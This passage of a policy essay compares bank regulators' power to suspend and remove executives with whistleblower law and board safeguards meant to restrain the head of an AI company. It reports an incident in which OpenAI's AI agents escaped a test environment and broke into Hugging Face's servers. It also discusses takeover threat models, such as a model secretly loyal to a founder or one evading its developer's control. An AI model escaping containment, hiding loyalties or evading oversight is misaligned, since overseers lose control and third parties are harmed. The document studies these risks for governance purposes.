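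Several agencies can suspend and remove bank executives, including the Federal Reserve (the Fed) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits. Lin and Menand (2022), in *The Banker Removal Power*, argue that bank owners cannot do this alone. Shareholders profit when a risky bet pays off, while government backing for banks shifts part of the losses to the public. Owners may therefore be content with an executive whom depositors have reason to fear.

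### Misconduct, effect and culpability

The statute, which the government publishes on govinfo, requires findings on three points. The FDIC's *Removal, Prohibition, and Suspension Actions*, a chapter of its enforcement manual, calls them misconduct, effect and culpability:

- Misconduct: the person has broken a law or a final order, taken part in an "unsafe or unsound practice", or breached a fiduciary duty.
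- Effect: because of the misconduct, the bank "has suffered or will probably suffer" loss or other damage, depositors' interests "have been or could be prejudiced", or the person has gained from it.
- Culpability: the misconduct involved personal dishonesty, or showed "willful or continuing disregard" for the bank's safety or soundness.

The words "will probably suffer" and "could be prejudiced" let a regulator act before anyone has lost money. "Could" is weaker, so acting on a danger to depositors requires less evidence than acting on a danger to the bank itself. But both phrases apply only to the harm, and the misconduct must already have happened. A regulator can remove a banker who has lied and whose lies may yet cost depositors money, but not one who is only likely to start lying. This resembles the two-level standard that some courts use for dangerous offenders.

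If a regulator has "reasonable cause to believe" that someone is "about to engage" in an unsafe practice, it can bring charges seeking a cease-and-desist order. Such an order can limit what the person does at the bank without removing them.

"Unsafe or unsound practice" is the vaguest phrase in the test, and Congress left it undefined. In *Bonan v. FDIC* (2026), the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, quotes the usual working definition from a 1966 memorandum, which covers conduct "contrary to generally accepted standards of prudent operation" that could, if continued, bring abnormal risk or loss. Frank Bonan, who chaired a small Illinois bank, pushed through a loan of about $1.26 million to a company belonging to two men who worked for him. The yearly payments came to about $93,000, more than the $89,000 the two men earned together, so bankers could recognise the loan as imprudent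 without having to predict the future.

Regulators have since proposed a rule to give the phrase a uniform meaning. Sufranski opposed the proposal in a public comment, warning that it would limit regulators' discretion.

Congress reached the present wording by trial and error. In 1966, according to Lin and Menand, it worried that regulators might remove bankers over differences of opinion about management, so it required personal dishonesty. A 1977 government review attributed most of the recent bank failures to self-serving or incompetent managers and noted that dishonesty was sometimes hard to prove. In 1978 Congress added disregard for the bank's safety as an alternative ground. In 1989, during a wave of failures, it dropped the requirements that a loss be "substantial" and that depositors be "seriously" prejudiced. In terms of the threshold formula, Congress raised its estimate of M,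 the harm of failing to act, as more banks collapsed.

### The notice, the hearing and the standard of proof

A removal case begins with a written notice that states the alleged facts and sets a hearing date, normally 30 to 60 days later. An administrative law judge, who hears cases for the agency, takes evidence from both sides and recommends a decision. In FDIC cases, the agency's board then decides. An order takes effect 30 days after the agency serves it, and the banker can ask a federal appeals court to overturn it within those 30 days.

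The statute does not specify a standard of proof, but it places the hearing under the Administrative Procedure Act. In *Steadman v. SEC* (1981), the Supreme Court held that the standard under that act is "more likely than not". That standard, combined with the word "could", lets a regulator act on a fairly small risk. On a natural reading, the regulator would have to show that the misconduct more likely than not took place and exposed depositors to a real danger, but it would not have to show that a loss was likely. The chance of a loss might be only 10%, for example.

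The appeals court checks whether the agency had substantial evidence, rather than deciding the facts again. The Sixth Circuit's *Calcutt v. FDIC* (2022) describes substantial evidence as "more than a scintilla of evidence but less than a preponderance". The agency's hearing is therefore the banker's main chance to contest the facts.

### Suspension before the hearing

Once the agency has served its notice, it can suspend the executive if it determines that suspension is "necessary for the protection of the depository institution" or its depositors' interests. The suspension starts when the executive receives the order. The executive then has ten days to ask a federal district court for a stay, which would pause the suspension until the agency finishes the case.

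This suspension is legally provisional, but vague suspicion is not enough to justify it. The agency must already have concluded that it has grounds for removal and set out the facts in its notice. The test is lower because the agency can rely on its own assessment of the evidence before anyone has questioned its witnesses. However, it must also find an urgent need to protect the bank or its depositors.

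The statute provides two other quick measures. The agency can suspend a banker whom a prosecutor or grand jury has charged with a serious crime of dishonesty if the banker's continued service "may pose a threat" to depositors or may damage public confidence. It can also order a bank to restore its records at once if they are too incomplete or inaccurate for the agency to work out the bank's financial condition.

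| Measure | What the agency must find | Takes effect | The person's or bank's remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order to restore records | Records too poor to show the bank's condition or an important transaction | On service | District court, within 10 days |
| Suspension with a removal notice | Grounds for removal, and a need to protect the bank or depositors | On service | District court, within 10 days |
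| Suspension after a criminal charge | A qualifying charge, and a possible threat to depositors or public confidence | On service | Agency hearing, on request within 30 days |
| Removal or industry ban | Misconduct, effect and culpability, after a hearing | 30 days after service | Appeals court, within 30 days |

The order to restore records fits the earlier example of a founder who switches off the logs of an AI model's use. A regulator with a similar power could make the company turn the logs back on without first proving what the founder meant to do.

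The weak point of the suspension power is that a suspension has no fixed end date and lasts until the agency drops the charges or makes a final order. Under the statute, a hearing should take place within about two months, but cases can take years, and by then a suspended executive has in effect lost the job. A mistaken suspension of that length would do nearly as much damage as a mistaken removal, so a suspension that long needs nearly as much evidence as a removal.

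### Harry Calcutt's case, element by element

Harry Calcutt ran Northwestern Bank in Traverse City, Michigan, from 2000 to 2013. Its biggest borrower, a group of 19 businesses controlled by the Nielson family, owed about $38 million. In September 2009 the group stopped paying. That November Calcutt agreed to lend the group another $760,000 and release $600,000 of collateral, and the group used the money to bring its old loans up to date.

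To establish misconduct, the FDIC relied partly on the bank's own rules. Northwestern's loan policy required a written analysis of the borrower's income and evidence of the collateral's value, and nobody had prepared either. The directors approved the deal only in March 2010, about four months after the bank paid out the money. The paper given to them described the loan as working capital and omitted that the deal had already happened. Calcutt replied that the errors in the paper were not his, that the directors had agreed orally beforehand, and that the deal gave a solvent borrower time to pay. The FDIC rejected his account and found both unsafe practices and breaches of duty.

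To show culpability, it relied on what he had told its examiners. In May 2010 he signed a questionnaire stating that he knew of no loans of the kind he had just arranged. He later accepted that the statement was wrong but called the error inadvertent. When examiners asked in September 2011 about collateral whose release he had authorised, he answered, "I thought we still had them."

The examiners could check Calcutt's answers because Cori Nielson, one of the borrower's managers, had sent them about 267 pages of correspondence. She was in a dispute with the bank over unpaid loans, and Calcutt argued that she had turned an FDIC official against him. The judge at his hearing stopped his lawyers from questioning witnesses about this, and the Sixth Circuit held that any error was harmless. The letters that Calcutt and his colleagues had written were evidence that did not depend much on Nielson's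 honesty, but he could fairly complain about losing the chance to test her motives.

The FDIC erred in judging the effect of Calcutt's misconduct. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Calcutt v. FDIC* (2023) lists the three harms the FDIC's board had found: a $30,000 write-off on the new loan, about $6.4 million in losses on the older ones, and the cost of investigating and managing the affair. The board thought it did not have to show proximate cause, meaning that the harm followed closely enough from the misconduct. The Sixth Circuit disagreed. It accepted the $30,000, held Calcutt responsible for only part of the $6.4 million because the bank would probably have lost some of it anyway, and rejected the investigation costs as normal business expenses.

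The Sixth Circuit still upheld Calcutt's ban, but the Supreme Court reversed the ruling in May 2023. The Court held that the FDIC, which had discretion over the penalty, had to reconsider the case under the correct test. In April 2026 the agency imposed the same lifetime ban and $125,000 fine. Orrick's *FDIC reaffirms prohibition order and penalty for former bank executive* (2026) reports that the agency now found his misconduct to be a "direct, substantial, and foreseeable" cause of losses, and rejected his argument that the wider economy was to blame. The agency also found that he had personally benefited from an unwarranted dividend, which satisfies the effect requirement even if the bank loses nothing.

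A regulator has to connect the harm to the executive's own conduct. That is harder when the regulator acts on a forecast, because there is no write-off yet to cite as evidence.

### How often regulators use the power

The best figures cover the Fed. Lin and Menand count 289 removal actions, including suspensions and bans, that it completed between 1980 and 2019, or 7.2 a year. In recent years the institutions it supervised had about 2.8 million employees. Other agencies have acted more often. Between January 2008 and September 2013, the FDIC issued removal orders against 86 people connected with failed banks, while the Fed issued four. The FDIC's monthly list of actions for April 2026 had one new notice seeking a ban and one decided case, Calcutt's (FDIC, 2026).

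Few of the Fed's orders removed anyone from a job, because about 91% barred people who had already left banking. In the early 1990s its targets were mostly chief executives, presidents, chairmen and directors, but by the late 2010s most were junior or mid-level employees whom their banks had already dismissed. Only three actions since 1989 dealt with poor oversight or reckless management. The Fed removed no senior executive of a major American bank over the 2008 financial crisis.

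These counts cannot show how many executives behaved better or resigned quietly because they knew a regulator could remove them. In the 1960s the Comptroller of the Currency, another bank regulator, argued that informal pressure worked better than formal removal. That may have been true in some cases, but it is also a convenient belief for an agency that prefers to avoid conflict. After Penn Square Bank failed in 1982, one of the Comptroller's senior officials told Congress that removal still required dishonesty, although Congress had changed that rule four years earlier.

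### Jes Staley and the letter to the regulator

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) can ban people from senior roles in finance if it finds that they are not "fit and proper". It also has written conduct rules. The case of Jes Staley, a former chief executive of Barclays, depended on three of them, according to Fountain Court Chambers' *Landmark decision on integrity in financial services cases* (2025). They required him to act with integrity, be open and cooperative with regulators, and disclose anything regulators would reasonably expect to be told.

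In 2019 the FCA asked Barclays about Staley's links to Jeffrey Epstein, a financier and convicted sex offender. Barclays replied that October in a letter that Staley had approved. The FCA later challenged the letter's claims that Staley and Epstein were not close and that their last contact was "well before" Staley joined the bank.

Staley's emails contradicted the first statement. He had called Epstein one of his "deepest" and "most cherished" friends in them, according to the FCA's *Upper Tribunal upholds Jes Staley ban* (2025). The second statement was also wrong, as MPA's *Staley also fined £1.1 million over misleading statements* reports that the two men were in touch days before Barclays announced Staley's appointment in October 2015 and had indirect contact in 2016 and 2017.

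Staley was able to contest the FCA's decision to ban and fine him in the Upper Tribunal, a court independent of the regulator, where he argued that the letter was accurate. Before the main hearing, the tribunal dealt with requests about further witnesses, whether he could give his main evidence orally, and what other documents the FCA should disclose, according to CMS's *Upper Tribunal Decision*.

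On 26 June 2025 the tribunal upheld the ban. Judge Timothy Herrington found that both statements were inaccurate, that Staley knew this, and that he had acted recklessly in approving the letter (4 Stone Buildings' *Staley v FCA* (2025)). The tribunal also found that he had a reason to play down the friendship and had not expected the full extent of his messages to come out. It cut his fine from £1.8 million to about £1.1 million. Comsure's *Upper Tribunal upholds Jes Staley ban* attributes the reduction to Barclays' decision to withhold deferred shares from him, so the lower fine does not suggest doubt about his conduct. Staley did not appeal further before the deadline.

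The allegation that Staley lacked candour was upheld because the FCA could prove it without judging his whole character. He already had a duty to be open when the regulator asked his bank about Epstein. He approved the bank's written answer, and his own emails showed that it was false. OpenAI's directors, who called Altman "not consistently candid", published no comparable statement that others could check.

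The FCA did not have to show that the letter had harmed Barclays or its customers. In a passage quoted by The Guardian, the tribunal said only that confidence in the financial system could have suffered. Regulators, like OpenAI's board, depend on what executives tell them, including about risks they cannot easily check. An executive's honesty with them therefore matters even when the subject is a friendship that may have little to do with whether the bank is safe.

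### Slow cases, settlements and late bans

The most obvious problem is how long these cases take. Calcutt gave examiners false answers in 2010 and 2011. The FDIC served its notice in 2013 and held a first hearing in 2015, but had to hold another in 2019 because of a Supreme Court ruling on how agencies appoint their judges. The Sixth Circuit put the resulting ban on hold in January 2021. When it ruled in June 2022, Calcutt was chairman of another Michigan bank. The case still isn't over, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Calcutt v. FDIC Sixth Circuit* (2026) supports his new appeal. Bonan's misconduct dated from 2015, and his court case ended in August 2026. Staley's case took almost six years from the letter to the judgment.

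Some of the delay protected the accused, and Calcutt won a correction to the law. But a ban so long after the events does little to protect the bank. A buyer took over Northwestern in 2014, six years before the first order against Calcutt.

Cost and delay can also push people to settle, and an innocent banker with less money than Calcutt might well do so. Two of Calcutt's colleagues accepted bans in 2015, and one also paid $75,000, though they may simply have thought the evidence was good. Courthouse News reports that Calcutt, who kept contesting his case, called his punishment "the death penalty of administrative sanctions". A banker who consents gives up the right to have an appeals court review the order, and one who fails to attend the hearing counts as consenting.

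Others object that the same agency investigates, prosecutes and decides cases. In Bonan's case the Seventh Circuit held that this combination does not by itself make a hearing unfair, and that he had shown no actual bias. It also rejected his claim to a jury trial, though it called the question close. The Chamber of Commerce argues for a jury in Calcutt's appeal. If courts agree, bankers would get a more independent decision, but probably not a faster one. Regulators would then have more reason to use suspensions, and suspended executives would wait longer for a decision.

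### What an AI company lacks

Bank regulators learn about misconduct by examining banks regularly, reading loan files and questioning executives, who must answer truthfully. Without those examinations, the FDIC would have had no false answers to use against Calcutt. The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission request documents from AI developers and evaluate their models, but it doesn't let the Commission remove a chief executive. At most AI companies, the people best placed to notice a false statement about safety are employees whose jobs depend on the person who made it.

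A banking ban also works because the state controls entry to the industry. Someone under a removal order cannot work at any insured bank or vote for a bank's directors, and can go to prison for knowingly taking part in a bank's affairs. The voting ban would stop a controlling founder from replacing the board, something Delaware law does not prevent. American law requires no similar licence to develop an AI model, so a chief executive removed from one company could immediately start another.

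Congress wrote nearly the same test for government-sponsored enterprises, companies such as Fannie Mae that support the mortgage market, but left out the clause about depositors (govinfo), which shows that the wording can be adapted to other industries. But the test also depends on agreement about what is unsafe. Bankers have seen many banks fail and broadly agree that nobody should lend large sums without checking the borrower's income. AI developers have no such record of failures, and they disagree about which practices are dangerous. The closest substitute for that agreement is probably a company's own written safety policy. The FDIC built much of its case against Calcutt on his bank's own loan policy.

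## AI company staff: what evidence protects someone who speaks up

Bank examiners can read an executive's files and then remove the executive. Engineers at an AI company may see similar evidence earlier, such as a missing log or a rewritten safety report. But they cannot suspend anyone, and in California their employer can generally dismiss them without giving a reason. The law can help by letting them pass evidence to someone with more power and by protecting them if an honest suspicion turns out to be wrong.

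### Who SB 53 protects, and on what evidence

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) bars frontier AI developers from retaliating against covered employees who report danger, or using contracts to prevent such reports. It covers only employees responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". A safety researcher clearly qualifies, but the chief executive's assistant probably does not, even though the assistant might be the first to see an incriminating message.

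Earlier drafts of California's AI law covered more people. A September 2025 analysis for the California State Assembly lists the removal of contractors among the late changes. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) also reports that late amendments narrowed who is eligible for protection.

Employees outside the covered group can still rely on section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code. According to an analysis for the State Senate, this older section protects employees who have reasonable cause to believe that their information discloses a violation of the law. It does not protect someone who has discovered a danger that breaks no law.

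To be protected under SB 53, an employee needs reasonable cause to believe either that the company has broken the act's rules or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" resulting from a catastrophic risk. This is a low standard, so the employee doesn't have to prove the problem.

An employee could meet the danger test even if a catastrophe is unlikely. Suppose the facts suggest a 30% chance that someone has disabled a safeguard, and the chance of a catastrophe without it would be 5%. The overall chance is 1.5%, but the employee could plausibly have reasonable cause to believe there is a substantial danger. The statute doesn't set a probability for "reasonable cause" or "substantial danger", so a court might disagree.

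A protected report may go to the state attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over the employee, or a covered colleague who can investigate or correct the problem. Journalists and outside evaluators are not on the list. In *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Luskin (2025) welcomes the protection for internal reporting. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also run an anonymous internal channel, where a good-faith belief is enough to make a report. Directors and officers must see the reports at least once a quarter, except those whom a report accuses. Quarterly review could be too slow if a founder could misuse a model within hours.

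If a company punishes a covered employee, the employee must show that the report more likely than not contributed to the decision. The company then needs clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway. This burden on the company matters because companies rarely admit to retaliation. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. SB 53 might not have protected her, because many dangers to children fall outside its definition of catastrophic risk.

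### Whether preparations to seize power would count

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident the model must also do one of the following:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
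- carry out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft by a human, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The founder in the Delaware example orders staff to switch off a model's logs and may be preparing to use the model to gain power over the government. A bloodless takeover would not meet the definition, because losing a democracy is neither an injury nor property damage. A violent takeover might kill enough people, but if the founder directed the model's cyberattacks, the model would be acting under human oversight and obeying its user. A lawyer could argue that a model secretly loyal to the founder evades its developer's control, because the developer is the company, not the person who runs it. That seems a fair reading, but a researcher who relied on it would be risking their job.

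The researcher would do better to report the missing logs. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) explain in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that SB 53 requires developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risk from their own use of their models, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. Large developers must also follow the safety framework they publish. If the framework promises to keep the logs, switching them off violates the act, and the researcher can report that without speculating about the founder's ambitions. But developers write these frameworks themselves, and Delaney and colleagues note that the law sets no minimum standard, so a founder could avoid a violation by promising very little.

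Section 1102.5 offers another route. Conspiring to overthrow the government by force is a federal crime, so any employee with reasonable cause to suspect such a conspiracy could report it to the police under that section. But a conspiracy takes at least two people, and Forethought fears that AI will let one person do what used to need many. A founder helped only by AI systems might not legally be part of a conspiracy.

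### The European rules and the federal proposal

The European Union's 2019 Whistleblower Directive protects people who report breaches of EU law, and Article 87 of the AI Act extends this protection to breaches of that act. Under the act's original timetable, the extension took effect on 2 August 2026. To be protected, people need reasonable grounds to believe, when they report, that their information is true. The protection also covers reasonable suspicions about breaches that have not happened yet but are very likely to.

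The directive also protects people who go public if they have reported to the authorities and received no adequate response, normally within three months, or if they have reasonable grounds to believe that the public interest faces an imminent or manifest danger.

European law covers a plan to seize power somewhat better than SB 53 does, because the AI Act's definition of systemic risk includes serious effects on public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, with no minimum number of deaths. Delaney and colleagues point out that the act does not specify whether it covers a model that a company uses only internally. The accompanying code of practice counts a developer's own use and requires protection against insider threats, but it binds only the companies that sign it. The EU whistleblower directive works through the national laws of member states, so an engineer in San Francisco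 probably could not rely on it.

US Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect people who report violations of federal law involving AI, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. Because it covers national security, it would make a planned takeover much easier to report. In August 2026, Sayidali and colleagues were still urging Congress to strengthen the federal proposals. Any bill Congress does not pass by early January 2027 will lapse, and supporters will have to reintroduce it.

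| Rule | People protected | What they must reasonably believe | Who may receive the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Employees who handle the risk of critical safety incidents | Catastrophic danger, or a breach of the act | State attorney general, federal authorities, managers, internal investigators |
| Labor Code section 1102.5 | Employees in California | A violation of the law | Government, law enforcement, managers, internal investigators |
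| EU directive, with the AI Act | Workers, contractors, job applicants and shareholders | An actual or very likely breach | The employer and authorities, and sometimes the public |
| Proposed federal act | Employees and contractors | A violation of federal law, or an unaddressed danger | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, managers |

### The 2024 "right to warn" letter

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had risked nearly $2 million in vested OpenAI equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. Sayidali and colleagues report that OpenAI backed down after press coverage. The signatories said that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help them, because many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

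They asked AI companies for four commitments, which have fared unevenly:

- *No agreements forbidding criticism about risk, and no financial penalty for it.* OpenAI released former staff from such agreements in 2024. SB 53 forbids contracts that block protected reports, but does not extend this to criticism in public.
- *An anonymous channel to the board, regulators and an independent expert body.* Large developers in California must now provide an internal channel. They do not have to include an independent body.
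- *A culture of open criticism, including in public, so long as trade secrets stay safe.* No American law requires this.
- *No retaliation against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.* The EU directive comes close, but SB 53 has nothing comparable.

Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* asked what the signatories had left out. The letter described no specific incident at either company, so outsiders had as little to check as they did when OpenAI's directors called Altman "not consistently candid". The signatories could fairly answer that the confidentiality agreements they were protesting stopped them from giving examples.

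### OpenAI's dismissals in October 2026

On 1 October 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on safety. Korbak and Balesni had taken part in OpenAI's investigation of an incident in which a swarm of its AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a hub for AI developers. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the nonprofit evaluator that OpenAI brought in to examine the incident.

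On 9 October OpenAI accused the three researchers of a "breach of trust". It said a thorough investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company alleged a pattern of misconduct but did not disclose specific reasons.

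The researchers had published their own account the day before. Korbak said OpenAI had told him, orally, not in writing, that the problem was how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni add that the investigation was unprecedented and that the company was developing its policies as it went along. They believe they never dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required.

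Balesni was working with other companies to keep models monitorable, meaning that people can follow a model's reasoning well enough to spot problems. According to the letter, he consulted his managers throughout and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. Wang said OpenAI's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. By the letter's account, she had permission to do so for recruiting work, had asked for the access to end, opened a sensitive message by accident, and told the executive within minutes.

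These accounts are partly compatible, because OpenAI could have objected to the specific things Korbak told METR while accepting that he should talk to METR. The main factual dispute is whether the policies were clear when the three acted, and dated documents could largely settle it. A rule that plainly forbade Korbak's messages before he sent them would support OpenAI, while a rule written afterwards or a manager's approval would support him. Neither side has published such evidence, so outsiders have no good basis for saying which account is probably true.

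OpenAI may have good reasons for saying little in public, including privacy and the risk of spreading the information it wants to protect. But it could have given each researcher the allegations in writing without revealing anything to outsiders. The three researchers say colleagues were also repeating an allegation about a shared board-level memo that nobody had raised with them.

OpenAI's leadership dismissed the three researchers on a broad ground, "breach of trust", and its directors had also used a broad ground against Altman, its chief executive, in 2023. Altman was back within days, but the researchers had far less power, so their dismissals stood even though OpenAI left the phrase unexplained. If staff cannot tell which conduct led to the dismissals, they are likely to avoid contact that the company would have allowed. The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal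 to end its work with METR, but it agreed in November to have METR assess it from inside the company.

The law probably does not protect the three researchers. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI, who explains that California protects disclosures inside a company or to the government, but not to private third parties or the press. Congressman Greg Casar said the case looked like OpenAI "firing whistleblowers". The researchers instead say they were doing authorised work, and whistleblower law was not designed to settle how much an employee may tell an evaluator the company has invited in. The state's attorney general issued OpenAI an investigative subpoena that same week. If the researchers had taken a protected concern to that office and shown that this contributed to their dismissal, OpenAI would have needed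 clear and convincing evidence of an independent reason, and alleging a "breach of trust" without details would not have been enough.

In an earlier case, OpenAI fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024. He said the background to this included his refusal to sign the November 2023 staff letter and a memo he had written about weak security. Zvi cautions in *OpenAI #8* that this is only Aschenbrenner's side, though OpenAI had not answered it after more than a week.

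### Reporting, refusing, resigning and mass pressure

Employees who fear a leader can report what they know, refuse to take part, resign, or join with colleagues to force a change. The threshold formula helps compare these options. If an action causes a loss W whether or not the leader is dangerous, and has probability q of preventing the harm M, it is worthwhile when the probability of danger exceeds W / (qM).

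A confidential report to someone who can investigate needs the least evidence of any step that might stop the leader. Suppose a mistaken report does 0.1 units of damage, mostly in wasted time, and a correct one has a 20% chance of preventing a harm of 90 units. The threshold is then 0.1/18, or about 0.6%. Telling the press might have a 30% chance of preventing the harm, but if it did 5 units of damage by exposing secrets, its threshold would be 5/27, or about 19%. This difference supports protecting reports to officials even when the evidence is weak, as SB 53 does, and setting stricter conditions for going public, as the EU directive does.

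Refusal is harder to judge. One person's refusal may only delay the company, since someone else can often do the work. If that delay counts as a harm of 0.5 and refusal has a 5% chance of preventing the feared harm, the threshold is about 11%. If an AI system could finish the task anyway and the chance fell to 1%, the threshold would rise to about 56%. Employees may still be right to refuse on weaker evidence, because they have a separate reason not to do something wrong themselves. Section 1102.5 protects refusal to take part in an activity that would break the law, but its refusal clause, unlike its reporting clause, does not mention reasonable cause. An employee who refuses an order that turns out to be lawful may therefore have no protection.

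Employees need no evidence to resign. But a quiet resignation rarely stops the harm, and it removes a witness from the company. An employee who has seen something alarming should usually report it before leaving, and keep only the records the law allows.

Staff need much stronger evidence for mass pressure, such as the November 2023 letter, because such pressure can wreck a company. If a campaign to remove a leader has an even chance of preventing the harm, the earlier threshold of 22% applies, which is about 40 times the threshold for a confidential report. A petition about policy needs less evidence. For example, management could consider the request in Pacing the Frontier, which 394 OpenAI employees signed, without anyone losing a job.

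### The case against low thresholds

Critics of low thresholds can point out that every report has some downside, even if small, and that a company may receive many. Suppose that each year 1% of a company's 2,000 employees mistake an innocent event for a sign of danger, producing 20 false reports. If a real plot exists in one year out of 50 and produces two accurate reports, only about one report in 500 is accurate. Treating each report as probably true would harm many innocent people, but an investigator who got used to false alarms might dismiss the real warning.

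The risk of leaks is a more serious objection when the information itself is dangerous. Delaney and colleagues treat employees and contractors as a major threat to AI companies because they could steal a model or misuse it, perhaps for a foreign government. They recommend that companies describe their defences against insiders only in a confidential annex for regulators, since a public description could help someone get around them. Bullock thinks the law probably should not protect disclosures to outside safety groups. His view is easier to accept where officials have the expertise to assess a report and the independence to act on it. Otherwise, an employee who follows the rules may be sending the evidence to someone who cannot use it.

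Rumours can hurt the people who raise concerns as much as the leaders they fear. After the October dismissals, the three researchers had to deny leaking information about OpenAI's models to The Information, a technology news site. Factions can also exploit a low threshold for evidence. A rival may report a leader to win an argument over strategy, and an employee who expects to be dismissed may file a complaint to make the dismissal look like retaliation. Several reports may look independent when they all come from one conversation, much as Sutskever's memo repeated what Murati had told him.

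These objections are strongest against acting on a report before anyone has checked it. Reporting can require little evidence while punishing the accused requires much more, as long as the person who receives the report first looks for documents and separate witnesses. The EU directive requires penalties for people who knowingly report false information, but does not penalise honest mistakes.

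## Proposed triggers for restraining the head of an AI company

An engineer who reports missing logs needs to reach someone who can restrain the chief executive and knows when to do it. Most published proposals for AI companies would limit what any chief executive can do, but they give boards much less guidance on when to act against a particular one.

### Published safeguards

Forethought treats senior executives as the most serious insider threat, because they may hold or demand permissions that let them use a model without its safeguards or build a hidden loyalty into the next model. It recommends security strong enough to stop them. A company could log all use of unguarded models, require several people to approve each use, or avoid training such models. Different teams would control different stages of development. Staff would take a digital fingerprint of each finished model and store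 copies in several safe places, so that people could later check whether anyone had altered the model.

In AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, Alex Kastner recommends early transparency rules, followed by tamper-proof oversight of every employee by the time AI systems can conceal their goals and pass them on to their successors. Every sufficiently powerful model, including those used only in-house, might also have to follow the company's model spec, which sets out how its models should behave. The chief executive would have only the access the job requires, and ideally nobody would understand the whole monitoring system.

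Stix and colleagues propose tiers of internal access based on need, and a dedicated board to supervise how a company uses its own models. Before using a highly advanced model internally, the company would describe the model's capabilities and safeguards to cleared staff and government agencies.

None of these safeguards requires evidence against anyone, and they do little to hinder an honest leader beyond some loss of speed. But a powerful leader might remove them. Forethought acknowledges this, but expects safeguards to be harder to remove if they are efficient and people understand the reasons for them. A leader also cannot unilaterally remove some of them, such as government oversight.

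These three proposals do not set out when a board should investigate, restrict or remove a chief executive. Forethought calls for strong, independent boards but does not say how much evidence a board needs before it acts. Its safeguards could still help produce evidence that would justify acting. For example, if a company requires two people to approve any use of a model without guardrails, a chief executive who uses one without that approval has broken a rule, and the directors can prove it without predicting what the chief executive will do next.

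### Removal powers at OpenAI and Anthropic

When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint and remove the directors of the for-profit company. Anthropic announced in 2023 that a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, would eventually choose most of its directors. A large enough majority of shareholders could change that arrangement without the trustees' consent.

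Under both designs, a separate body can change the board, and the board can replace the chief executive. Neither announcement named conduct that would oblige the directors to investigate or suspend anyone. Directors working from those terms alone would, much like OpenAI's in 2023, have the power to dismiss the chief executive but no rule about when to use it.

### What could set off action

A trigger could be specified conduct, the capability of the company's models, or an independent investigator's finding. Kastner proposes a version of the capability trigger. The other triggers in the table are extrapolations from the published safeguards and from the rules for banks and controlling shareholders.

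| Trigger | Evidence that would satisfy it | Who would hold the evidence | How someone could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| False written statement to the board | The statement, and a record that contradicts it | Board secretary, safety staff, lawyers | Giving only oral or vague assurances |
| Skipped safety review | A launch with no matching approval | Review body, release engineers | Calling a new model an update |
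| Undisclosed access to an unguarded model | Access logs and a missing approval | Security staff, and ideally someone outside the company | Using a subordinate's account |
| Capability level | Test results above a level set in advance | Evaluation staff, outside evaluators | Testing late or half-heartedly |
| Independent finding | A signed report on specified facts | The investigator, a board committee | Choosing a friendly investigator or narrowing the question |

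A rule against false written statements is useful only if the chief executive has to put statements in writing. Regulators could prove their cases against Calcutt and Staley partly because Calcutt had signed a questionnaire and Staley had approved a letter. An AI company could require its chief executive to certify, before each major launch, which reviews the model had passed, when, and who approved them. If the chief executive reassured directors by phone instead, the missing certification would be obvious in the company's records.

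When the trigger is a skipped review, the reviewers should decide which models need one, since a chief executive who makes that decision can avoid the trigger by exempting a model. The rule should also cover models that the company uses only internally. Delaney and colleagues note that Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with advanced cyberattack abilities, was available inside the company for at least six weeks before Anthropic announced it. A rule limited to public releases would not cover the period when insiders have a model that outsiders do not know about.

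Delaney and colleagues suggest that companies tell regulators how many people have each kind of access to a model, including access to its weights (the numbers that make it work) and to versions with fewer safety filters. Companies would also report security violations, whether or not anyone had established malicious intent. Directors could likewise act before establishing intent. An unapproved login would be enough to justify questions and a temporary restriction, and the directors could consider the reason for it before deciding whether to remove the head of the company.

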